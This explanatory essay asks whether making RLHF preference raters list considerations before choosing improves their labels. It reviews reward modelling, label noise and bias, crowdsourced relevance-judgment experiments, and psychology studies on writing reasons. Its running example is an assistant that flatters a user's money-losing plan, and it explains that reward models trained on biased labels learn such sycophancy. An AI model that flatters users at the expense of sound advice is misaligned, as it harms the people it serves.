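# Does Making Raters List Considerations First Improve Preference Labels?

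## Preference labels and the ways to ask for considerations first

A large language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to make its answers useful to people, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions, and the system learns to raise its score. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) define RLHF as learning the objective from people's judgments instead of from a hand-written rule.

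Those judgments are usually comparisons. Nobody can write a general formula for a good answer, and few people could write the best answer themselves, but most can look at two answers and say which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a core reason the method works. Each comparison produces a preference label, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt the rater judged better. The rater is normally a paid person, but can also be another AI model, called an AI judge.

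In the simplest interface, raters only choose the better response. A developer could instead require listing first, where raters write or mark some considerations, such as the good and bad points of each response, before giving the label. Listing first improves labels if raters then more often pick the response that is better by the standard in the developer's instructions.

### An example: the card debt

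In an invented example, a user plans to invest $5,000 at 6% a year while owing $5,000 on a credit card at 22%. They describe the plan to an assistant and ask for its approval. Response A praises the plan and congratulates the user on thinking ahead. Response B advises paying off the card first, because over a year the user would pay about $1,100 in interest on the card and earn only $300 from the investment. A user who follows A would end the year about $800 worse off than one who follows B.

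A rater who lists first might write something like this:

| | Points for | Points against |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | Warm; gives the approval the user asked for; encourages investing | Ignores the 22% debt; endorses a plan that loses about $800 in a year |
| Response B | Notices the debt; gives the two figures that settle the matter; names a next step | Withholds the approval; may read as a lecture |

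Each response has three points for it and two against, so counting points doesn't show which is better. The rater still has to decide that $800 matters more than a pleasant tone.

### How a project collects a label

To collect a preference label, a developer samples two responses to a prompt from a model and shows them side by side to a rater, who picks a point on a scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points with no middle, so raters couldn't choose a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also ruled out ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, because they wanted raters to look harder at small differences, though raters could reject both responses as invalid. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model described in *Training language models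 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained on every pair within the ranking, which meant six pairs for four responses and thirty-six for nine.

Most of this detail disappears before training. Developers commonly reduce even an answer on an eight-point scale to "chosen" and "rejected", as Lambert notes. The training data then contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the rater's reasons. A list of considerations can therefore affect the trained model only by changing which response is chosen, unless the developer also trains on the list.

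Two teams tried training models on the extra material raters provide, and neither saw a clear gain. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, trained a reward model to predict some of the raters' other answers as well as their final choice, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a human justification followed by a verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons, while a version trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0. Other training methods might do better, but for now the case for having raters list considerations first depends on whether it improves their choices.

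Instructions also matter because they define what "better" means, and listing considerations can't resolve instructions that leave this open. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, and a user hoping for a yes might honestly prefer Response A. Wang and colleagues told raters to favour a response that pushes back on a false premise, which points to B. But they also ranked following the prompt's instructions above correctness, so a rater who takes the request for approval literally has some grounds for choosing A.

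### From labels to scores

A reward model turns the labels into something a training algorithm can use. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score of a response to a prompt. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability.

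Training works by penalizing surprise. For each label, the reward model computes the probability of the choice that the rater made, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose many raters judge the same pair, a share p of them choose B, and the model currently predicts a share q. The average penalty is then −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version: the best-fitting model reproduces the preference rates in the data, provided that some set of scores can represent them. (Scores cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

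So we can calculate the gap between two scores from the labels. If 75% of raters prefer B in the card case, then rB − rA = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

If 20% of the labels flip at random because raters misread, click the wrong button or lose concentration, B keeps 80% of its 75% and gains 20% of A's 25%, for a new share of 60% + 5% = 65%. The gap shrinks to ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62, but B still ranks above A. This holds for any rate of random flipping below one half, because the flips move B's share towards 50% without reaching it.

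A different kind of error can reverse the majority. Suppose nobody clicks carelessly, but 40% of the raters who would have chosen B on a careful reading fall for the praise and choose A, while nobody switches from A to B. B's share drops from 75% to 45%, which gives A the majority.

| What happens to the labels | Share choosing B | Score gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | +1.10 |
| 20% flip at random | 65% | +0.62 |
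| 40% of B's supporters switch to A | 45% | −0.20 |

### Noise and bias

Random flips are noise, which has no consistent direction and shrinks when many labels are averaged. The pull of the praise is bias, an error in a consistent direction that averaging doesn't remove. A million labels at 45% would only train the reward model more firmly to score praise of the plan higher, and a language model trained on those scores would learn to praise.

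Averaging reduces noise in practice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that in OpenAI's summarization project, single raters agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority vote of three raters agreed on 77%. Agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of correctness, since both groups may share a blind spot. Most projects cannot afford three votes per comparison, and this one usually bought a single label per pair. The averaging then happens inside the reward model, across many similar pairs.

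Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose partly confirm the arithmetic. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, took about 160,000 pairs published by Anthropic, swapped the winner and loser in a random fraction of them, and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. For a pair with a true rate of 75%, the formula predicts that the gap halves at 23%, which is between the two. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy on fresh pairs by less than one percentage point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend its theory predicted still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

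Noise still does some harm. Even with 10% of pairs swapped, Wu's small model reversed its ordering of about one test pair in nine. The harm also depends on which pairs are swapped. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps, the model reversed 40% of its orderings, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the widest gaps. Real raters presumably err most often on close calls, so real noise probably does more damage than the same amount spread evenly.

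Lambert lists several known biases in raters, who give too much weight to the opening of a response, favour length and reward agreement with the user. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. Response A is a plain case of sycophancy, which is telling a user what they want to hear at the expense of good advice.

How much listing first could help depends on whether it reduces noise or bias. If it only reduces noise, a developer can get the same benefit by collecting more labels. In the card case, with 20% of labels flipped at random, it takes a little over three times as many labels to be equally sure which response leads. Collecting them may or may not cost more than paying raters to write lists. If listing reduces bias, more labels can't replace it. And if listing adds a bias of its own, such as towards whatever is easiest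 to put into words, the labels could become less noisy but worse overall.

All of this assumes that a "true" 75% exists before anyone measures it, which is an idealization. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question frames the comparison, so asking for considerations may help form the preference it was meant to clarify.

### What "listing first" covers

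Very different tasks go under this description, and evidence about one of them need not carry over to the next.

The loosest way to ask is free text, where the rater writes whatever reasons come to mind and then chooses. Psychologists have long used a version called reasons analysis, in which people write why they like or dislike something before they rate it. The rater picks the topics, so a rater who overlooked the card debt will not write about it.

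A form with boxes for pros and cons is stricter. Raters must enter at least one good and one bad point for each response, as in the table above, so a rater who likes Response A must still find a fault in it. The rater may list a trivial fault just to fill the box.

With aspect ratings, the developer picks the topics and the rater scores each one separately. Wang and colleagues had raters score both responses from one to five on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before stating a preference. An aspect score can be close to an overall verdict. In their data, the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference, although raters still leaned consistently one way in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters gave each response an overall score from one to seven and answered yes-or-no questions, such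 as whether it gave harmful advice, before they ranked the set. The overall score is closer to a verdict than a consideration, so those raters had largely judged each response before they compared any.

Raters can tie their reasons to the text by highlighting or pasting the words that count for or against a response. Annotation researchers call these excerpts rationales. For Response B, the obvious choice is the sentence with the $1,100 and the $300. Response A is harder because its main fault is something it leaves out, so there are no words to copy.

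Factual questions ask what a response contains, not how good it is, such as whether it mentions the card debt or gives the yearly cost. The summarization raters did something similar. Before seeing the original post or comparing two summaries, they wrote "naive interpretations" of what each summary seemed to mean. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, this revealed ambiguities that a rater who already knew the post might have missed.

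*WebGPT* has the most elaborate procedure of these projects, and it combines several kinds. Raters judged how trustworthy each answer's sources were, then marked how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was to the question. Next, they compared the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence. Finally, they made an overall choice, "weighing everything up". The team designed this procedure to reduce label noise, but for most of the project it required the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons and made everything except the final choice optional in the rest.

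None of these methods is the same as the common practice of asking raters to justify their choice afterwards. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, raters explained their preference in 10 to 50 words, starting with which response was better and by how much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let raters add optional notes explaining their preference. Such notes can help a developer audit the labels, but raters write them too late to use them in making the choice. The distinction isn't always clear, because a rater who expects to write a justification may choose with it in mind, and a rater who must list considerations first may pick a favourite at first glance and write the list to suit.

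### The answers in dispute

One view is that listing considerations first improves labels, because raters look at things like the card debt before the praise influences them. Another is that it makes labels worse by drawing attention to reasons that are easy to state and away from those that matter. A third is that the effect depends on the task and the rater. A fourth is that raters should score the considerations separately and a formula should compute the preference.

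They differ on whether listing considerations makes labels more consistent, whether it weakens anchoring (the pull of an early number or impression on a later judgment), whether it stops raters from rewarding flattery, whether the written reasons guide the choice or merely justify it, and whether the extra work tires raters enough to cancel the gain. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because companies rarely publish how they collect labels. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 he knew of no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Much of the argument therefore draws on psychology and on older kinds of annotation.

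## The case that listing first improves labels

People who favour listing first often argue that it reduces raters' financial incentive to skim. If raters get a fixed fee per comparison, one who skims both responses and clicks after ten seconds makes nine times as much per hour as one who reads for ninety. The developer can't easily tell them apart, because either click could be an honest opinion. A required list narrows this pay gap. A rater has to read Response B to write that it gives the yearly cost of the card debt, and after that, choosing honestly takes no extra work.

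Honest raters may also benefit, because they skim too. Having to name a fault in Response A makes them reread it, which gives a rater who liked the congratulations a second chance to notice that the response leaves out the debt. Psychologists have studied a similar instruction, to consider the opposite, as a remedy for hasty judgment. The list also stays on file, so a second rater or an auditor can check whether the reasons fit the label.

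McDonnell, Lease and colleagues argue in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) that forming a reason is part of forming any coherent judgment, whether or not the instructions ask for one. On this view, a careful rater already forms a reason, and requiring raters to write it down only ensures that nobody skips this step.

The two main experiments behind this case took place on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace where people do small tasks for a few cents each. Workers in both experiments rated one item at a time and never compared two.

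### Checkable questions before a rating

In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh had workers rate 14 Wikipedia articles and compared their ratings with those of Wikipedia administrators, who are experienced editors. In the original version of the task, workers scored each article from one to seven on overall quality and on several specific qualities, such as accuracy, neutrality and structure. They also had to write what improvements the article needed. Each task paid five cents.

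Of 210 comments, 102 were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in less than a minute. Eight of the 58 workers supplied 73% of the responses that the researchers flagged as suspect.

The researchers then put four questions with checkable answers before the rating. Workers entered how many references, images and sections the article had, and gave four to six keywords summarizing its contents. They then gave a single rating for overall quality and explained it in a comment box. The researchers wanted a believable fake response to be "as effortful as completing the task in good faith".

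| | Ratings and comment box | Four checkable questions, then rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time (minutes:seconds) | 1:30 | 4:06 |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The drop in junk answers is far too large to be luck, but several things changed at once. The researchers ran one version after the other and did not randomly assign workers to them. They had refused to pay for invalid responses the first time, so the worst offenders may have stayed away from the rerun. They also judged junk by suggestions for improvement in the first version and by keyword summaries, which are easier to supply, in the second. Workers must also have spent some of the extra time counting pictures.

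The correlation is the closest thing here to a measure of label quality, but 14 articles are too few to estimate it precisely. With that many articles, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8, and 0.66 with one from 0.2 to 0.9. If we treat the two versions as separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than half the time. The later version also averaged about 20 ratings per article instead of 15, which by itself raises a correlation slightly.

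The failed version of the experiment already asked workers for considerations. They scored individual qualities and wrote down faults, much as a rater would on a pros-and-cons form, and nearly half of the comments were worthless. So the experiment supports listing when someone can check the answers, and counts somewhat against open comment boxes.

### An excerpt with every rating

McDonnell and colleagues saw that a worker can answer separate check questions correctly and still do the real task at random. So they tied the extra work to the judgment itself, requiring workers to support each rating with two or three sentences copied from the text.

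Workers judged search results. They read a search topic and a description of what the searcher wanted, then rated a web page on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". The researchers chose 700 pages already judged by assessors for TREC, a long-running evaluation programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They collected five judgments of each page without an excerpt and five with one, or 3,500 per design. Anyone could take part, with no entry test or hidden test questions, and both versions paid five cents. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues later published a longer analysis of the same experiment in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020).

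Workers who guess will still agree sometimes, so the researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. When workers judged pages simply as relevant or not, the excerpt raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.79. If workers used the two labels about equally often, two people judging the same page agreed about 80% of the time without excerpts and about 90% with them. Accuracy, the share of individual judgments that matched TREC's, rose from 65% to 80%.

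| Design | Agreement (kappa) | Accuracy of one judgment | Accuracy of five combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 0.61 | 65% | 84–86% |
| Rating and excerpt | 0.79 | 80% | 92% |
| Rating and excerpt, odd excerpts removed | | | 96% |
| One judge, then reviewers | 0.85 | 85% (judge plus one reviewer) | 96% |

The researchers discarded the excerpts before computing the second row, so the whole gain came from requiring workers to supply them. The gain is large, because if workers erred independently, it would take a majority vote of seven people at 65% accuracy to match one person at 80%.

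Requiring an excerpt also seemed to add little time. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without, although marking such passages had doubled the time in an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues. These experienced workers were 8% of the roughly 415 people who tried each design, or about 33, but they produced around half of the judgments. Over their first 20 tasks, their times fell more slowly in the excerpt version before the two converged.

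Kutlu and colleagues suggest that the times converged because both tasks require the same thinking, which the excerpt only makes explicit. That would explain the similar times, but not the difference in accuracy. In the 43% of the data that remained after a later loss, experienced workers scored 63% without the excerpt and 78.5% with it. Writing down the decisive passage should not have added 15 points if they had been finding it all along, so it is more likely that many of them had not been looking for it.

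The excerpt may also have changed who did the work. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their tasks, so someone after quick money could skip the excerpt version and take an easier job for the same five cents. The researchers acknowledge that equal pay may have led some people to avoid the task, abandon it or rush. A developer who recruits from an open marketplace gains whether the excerpt changed who took the task or how they worked. One with a fixed team of screened raters would gain only from the change in how people worked, and the experiment can't show how large that effect was.

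### Using the excerpts afterwards

The record that workers leave behind has uses of its own, and the researchers tried two.

In one, they dropped judgments whose excerpts looked unlike everyone else's. A program scored the similarity of every pair of excerpts for a page by the share of matching characters. It rounded the highest score down to the nearest tenth and kept only the judgments whose excerpt scored at least that high with another excerpt. If the closest pair scored 0.87, for example, the cut-off was 0.8. Combining the remaining judgments raised accuracy from 92% to 96%.

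This filter works when there is one obvious passage to find, but preference labeling often has no such passage. In the card case, four hurried raters might all paste the sentence that congratulates the user while a fifth writes about the missing debt, and the filter would discard the fifth.

In the other design, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt, then four reviewers saw both, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained why. During the pilot, a worker rated a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted a passage about dogs that "all require a new home". A reviewer noticed the contradiction and corrected the rating. In the main experiment, the first worker was wrong on 22% of pages. Review corrected the ratings on 18% of all pages and did not make any correct rating wrong.

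The reviewers' kappa of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks because they all started from the same suggested answer, which would increase their agreement even if it were wrong. The experiment also had no condition in which reviewers saw the rating without the excerpt, so some of the benefit may come simply from taking a second look.

### Figures that do not fit together

If five people are each right 65% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right 76% of the time. The published accuracy for five workers without excerpts is higher, at 84% by majority vote and 86% with a statistical method that gives reliable workers more weight. (The conclusion of Kutlu and colleagues' paper gives 82%.) Neither paper explains the difference.

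No pattern of errors, including a mix of easy and hard pages, can account for it given the agreement that the researchers report. If 65% of all judgments were right and pairs of workers agreed about 80% of the time, the majority could have been correct on at most 78% of pages. Reaching that limit would require an odd split: all five workers right on 45.5% of pages, exactly three right on 32.5%, and all five wrong on the remaining 22%.

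The researchers combined votes on the four-point scale before reducing them to relevant or not, so two matching correct votes could tie with three wrong votes that split two to one. Some pages might therefore get the right label despite a wrong majority, but even if every possible tie were resolved correctly, the ceiling would still be only about 84.5%.

The excerpt version has the same problem, with a limit of 87% and a published figure of 92%. At least one set of numbers must contain an error or use a different way of counting. Because the published figure exceeds the limit for both designs, the comparison between them may well still hold, but the jump from 65% to 80% is less trustworthy than its size suggests. The five-worker figures are a more cautious guide. In those figures, the excerpt cut errors roughly in half, from 14–16% of pages to 8%, and with 700 pages this is unlikely to be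 due to chance.

### When the excerpt came

The published descriptions don't specify whether workers provided the excerpt before or after the rating, but the wording suggests they did so afterward. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues (2017) write that the excerpt task "extends the standard task to also request a rationale" supporting the worker's decision. The instructions for reviewers include a story in which a man named Tom decided how relevant the page was and also provided a quotation to support his decision.

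If the rating did come first, this experiment is direct evidence for requiring reasons but only indirect evidence for requiring them before the rating. Deterrence works in either order, because a worker who knows that an excerpt is due has to look at the page and may well look for a passage while reading. A developer could then get much the same benefit from the notes that raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* wrote after choosing.

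The other half of the argument depends on order, because the considerations have to reach raters before they settle on a favourite. The main support for this half is the Wikipedia experiment, where the questions did come before the rating, but its evidence on accuracy is weak.

### Weaker results at a larger scale

Two years later, much the same team collected about 25,000 judgments of 5,000 pages, all with excerpts. In *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), the majority vote of five workers matched the TREC assessors on only 80% of pages, down from 92%. Filtering by overlap now lowered accuracy, to 78% with a simple majority. The researchers had changed the topics, how they chose pages and several other details, so they can't say what caused the fall.

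One of those changes had a large effect of its own. On 370 pages, the team compared workers who judged pages for one topic at a time with workers who switched between topics, as in the original experiment. Majority accuracy was 78.1% in the first group and 67.3% in the second. The mixed-topic workers supplied excerpts, yet they did worse than the earlier workers who supplied none. Requiring an excerpt therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of accuracy, and other features of the task can matter about as much. The result doesn't refute the earlier comparison, because the pages differed and the follow-up had no version without excerpts.

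These figures, at least, are what one would expect. The published breakdown implies that single judgments were right about 73% of the time. If workers' errors had been independent, a five-person vote would have been right 87% of the time. It was right 80% of the time, presumably because workers tended to make mistakes on the same pages.

The excerpts also show that some workers were not deterred. In 11.5% of all judgments, the excerpt came from a different document. A program can catch this by searching the page for the pasted words.

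The researchers inspected 200 pages on which the majority had disagreed with TREC. They attributed about 16% of the workers' errors to careless or dishonest work and roughly 80% to misunderstanding the topic or missing relevant content. Requiring an excerpt can make relevant content harder to miss, but a worker who has misunderstood the question will sincerely choose an excerpt to support the wrong answer.

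The same inspection supports the claim that a record is useful. The researchers thought 27% of the judgments they agreed with were right by accident, for example because the excerpt came from another page. They could not have seen this from the labels alone. In preference data, a developer could likewise flag a rater who lists three serious faults in Response A and then chooses it.

Research by other teams, as Kutlu and colleagues summarize it, is mixed:

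- Hosseini and colleagues had workers enter the opening word of the sentence that settled a page's relevance, along with several other quality checks. Accuracy with three workers was 82%, against 75% for a simpler task, but nobody can say which check helped.
- Chang and colleagues asked for free-text justifications when people labelled images, and found that the justifications alone did not improve accuracy.
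- Drapeau and colleagues had workers justify an answer and then reconsider it in light of an opposing argument. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further.

Chatbots may also have made lists easier to fake since these experiments. In 2016, a rater had to take the time to invent a plausible reason. A rater today can paste both responses into a chatbot and get a list of pros and cons within seconds, which may be much faster than reading them. Developers might then have to watch how raters work instead. In *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling and pauses for part of the follow-up data and used them to predict which labels were correct. The predictions were right 70.3% of the time, slightly better than the 65.6% that always guessing "correct" would have scored.

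### From search results to preferences

Judging a search result mostly means finding information. If a page contains the information, a worker who has to paste the relevant passage can hardly overlook it. Comparing two responses also involves finding things, such as the interest figures in Response B, but the rater must then weigh them against a pleasant tone. The search experiments required no such weighing, so their results apply best to comparisons that depend on a fact or an overlooked instruction, and least well to those that depend on style.

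Omissions are hard to support with an excerpt in both settings. A passage can prove that a page is relevant, but not that the rest of the page contains nothing useful. Some workers who rated a page irrelevant entered "N/A". The researchers considered waiving the excerpt for such pages but kept it, because "not relevant" would then have taken less work and people might have chosen it for that reason. Preference forms carry the same risk, because a rater can copy Response A's praise but not the debt warning it left out.

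Search relevance labels can also be checked against an outside standard, the TREC assessors' judgments, though it is less reliable than the word "accuracy" suggests. When the researchers reviewed those 200 disputed pages, they agreed with the TREC assessors on only 51.5% of them. Preference labels usually have no outside standard, only the developer's instructions and perhaps the opinion of its staff. Higher agreement among raters is then harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the form biased them all in the same way.

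The search team believed that excerpts would be especially useful for subjective tasks but left testing this to others. Researchers working with more subjective material have so far mostly studied other questions. In *Explaining Why* (2022), Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues had 332 people label film reviews as positive or negative and mark the words that supported each label. They varied the instructions and the interface to see which words people would mark, and did not set out to test whether marking words improved the labels.

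## The case that listing first makes labels worse

In the search experiments, a worker who looked harder could usually find the passage that settled the question. Opponents of listing first worry about comparisons with no such passage, where a careful reader can tell which response is better but cannot say why. If a developer requires that reader to give reasons, the reader may replace a good judgment with a worse one that is easier to explain.

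The argument comes mainly from the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his collaborators, who asked people why they liked things and then checked whether their preferences had changed. Their subjects judged jam, university courses and posters rather than pairs of AI responses, but they wrote down their reasons before giving ratings, much as a developer would require raters to do.

### How writing reasons can change a preference

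In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) give the example of people looking at a Monet painting. They like it, but when they consider why, they think that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither had much to do with their first reaction. Making these criticisms leads them to decide that they like the painting less than they had thought.

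On this account, people can't fully tell what causes their feelings, so they offer reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. They then give those reasons more weight than before, and give less weight to whatever is hard to describe. This moves the attitude they state towards the one the reasons imply. Later, when nobody is asking for reasons, they return to their old weighting and their old attitude.

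Listing considerations can make a judgment worse even when every item on the list is true, because the rater may give the items the wrong weights. Wilson and colleagues assume that people who aren't asked to list anything often weigh things well enough to satisfy themselves, even if they couldn't say what the weights are. The argument depends on that assumption, because someone who starts with bad weights might benefit from having them disturbed.

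The researchers accept that people also think up reasons for what they already feel. Writing down reasons changes people's minds only when the reasons that come to mind most easily go against their first reaction.

The last step does little to help a developer. A rater may well return to their old opinion of two responses later that day, but the reward model trains on the label they gave while the reasons were fresh.

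### Strawberry jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested the idea by having 49 college students taste strawberry jam. Jam was convenient because an outside standard already existed. *Consumer Reports* magazine had ranked 45 brands using trained tasters, who scored each on 16 characteristics such as sweetness, aroma and spreadability, according to an article on the trade site Game Developer. The students tasted the brands ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, so the differences in quality were large.

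Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who restaged the experiment for a teaching video, describe the procedure. After tasting the jams, one group wrote why they liked or disliked each one, supposedly just to organize their thoughts. The control group wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The experimenter threw these sheets away. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group each student was in, then handed out a form for rating the jams from one to nine. Students put the completed forms in a covered box.

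The researchers correlated each student's ratings with the experts' ranking. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports an average correlation of 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among students who had written reasons. The difference was statistically significant, and the 0.11 was not distinguishable from zero. If the students had instead labeled the better of two jams, a standard approximation based on these correlations suggests that control students would have agreed with the experts about 69% of the time, and students who had written reasons about 54% of the time.

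That is a large effect, but the study used only five jams. Every student tasted the same five, so testing more students would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show whether other jams would give the same result. One brand with an easily described fault could account for much of the difference.

### Rating every attribute

The second study in the same paper is larger and closer to what a labelling project might do. Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose among college courses and compared their choices with expert opinion, measured by students' evaluations of the courses. Some participants analysed their reasons, as in the jam study, while others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the controls' did.

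The group that rated every attribute came closest in this research to using a form with fixed considerations. Because the form covered all the attributes, these students couldn't dwell only on whatever was easiest to say, which was the supposed problem with the jam, but their choices still got worse. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes moderates people's judgments, so they distinguish less between the options.

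For example, suppose one course beats another by four points on teaching quality, and the differences on nine other attributes cancel out. A student who gives teaching half the weight would rate the first course two points higher overall, while one who has just filled in a box for each of the ten attributes and weights them equally would rate it only 0.4 points higher. A rater who simply counts the entries in the card debt table would make the same mistake of weighting them all equally.

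If a form shrinks all score gaps by the same proportion, the damage resembles noise, and a developer can make up for it by collecting more labels. For example, if 75% of raters would choose B in a pair without the form, halving the score gap lowers B's share to about 63%. The developer then needs a little over four times as many labels to be equally sure that B leads.

Real forms may not shrink differences evenly, so the choice of boxes could matter as much as the decision to include any. If four boxes concern style and one concerns correctness, a rater who weighs them equally will lean towards style, and collecting more labels won't correct that.

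### Posters to take home

Wilson and colleagues raise an objection to their own jam study. There may be no correct answer about jam, so preferring a different brand from the experts may do no harm. In their next experiment, they therefore judged each choice by how happy the participant was with it a few weeks later.

The participants were 43 women studying at the University of Virginia. Each saw five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, that had been popular in an earlier test. The other three were humorous posters, one with a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon and two with photographs of cats. One group wrote half a page on why they liked or disliked each poster, while the control group wrote about their studies and career plans.

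The experimenter threw away the participants' reasons and left the room while they rated the posters. They then learned, to their surprise, that they could take one home. They chose alone, from bins of posters rolled up with the blank side out, so the experimenter couldn't see which one they took.

| | Controls | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1–9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
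| Average rating of the humorous posters (1–9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction (in standard deviations from the average) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

Chance alone would produce a split in choices this uneven about one time in fifty. But if two of the eight women who wrote reasons and took a humorous poster had taken a painting instead, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

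The women's reasons fit the proposed mechanism. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), but the numbers were closer for the paintings (1.59 against 1.20). Apparently the good points of the humorous posters were easier to put into words. An assistant judged what attitude each woman's reasons implied, and on average this correlated at 0.93 with the ratings she then gave. The correlation doesn't by itself show that writing reasons changed the women's attitudes, because someone who already liked a poster would also write good things about it. The comparison with the controls, only one of whom took a humorous poster, is better evidence that it did.

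About 25 days later, a different experimenter telephoned and reached 40 of the 43 participants. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had written reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than the controls. Both groups had rated their chosen posters equally highly on the day they chose them, so the disappointment seems to have set in later, as we would expect if an earlier attitude had returned.

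If writing reasons lowered satisfaction by leading women to the wrong poster, those who wrote reasons and still took a painting should have been satisfied with it. But their satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with +0.23 for controls who took a painting, a difference more than half as large as the gap between the full groups. This may be chance, since the subgroups had only 14 and 19 women, and some women may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh. But writing reasons might also make people less satisfied with a choice without changing it, in which case the satisfaction result is weaker evidence about the quality of the choice.

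*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* offers a simpler reading of the experiment. A poster's only purpose is to please its owner, so the owner's immediate feeling is a good guide, and deliberation did harm by moving people away from that feeling. On this reading, listing would do less harm, or even help, when the first reaction is a poor guide, as it is for a rater charmed by the congratulations in the card debt case.

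Later satisfaction is the right test when a developer wants to know which answer people would like to receive. It fits less well when written instructions define "better", because the standard then comes from outside the rater, as it did in the jam study. The harm appeared under both standards, so it is harder to attribute to the choice of standard.

### Choices made to be defended

If their lists are kept on file, raters may expect someone to read them. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer pick the option with the best reasons behind it, and that they do this more when they expect others to judge the choice.

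He had 372 marketing students choose between products. He promised half of them complete confidentiality. The others had to put their names on the questionnaire, and he told them the class would evaluate their choices from a printed booklet and might ask them to justify their decisions.

In one choice, students compared a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack with a rating of 75. Some students also saw a third six-pack that was plainly worse than one of the two. For example, adding a $3.10 six-pack with a rating of 75 makes the $2.80 one look good, because the $2.80 one has the same rating and costs less. This gives students an indisputable argument for the $2.80 beer, but doesn't help them decide whether ten more points of quality are worth another 90 cents.

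| Third beer on offer | Chose the $2.80 beer in confidence | Chose the $2.80 beer expecting to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 73% |
| $3.10, quality 75 | 67% | 87% |
| $2.20, quality 65 | 57% | 53% |

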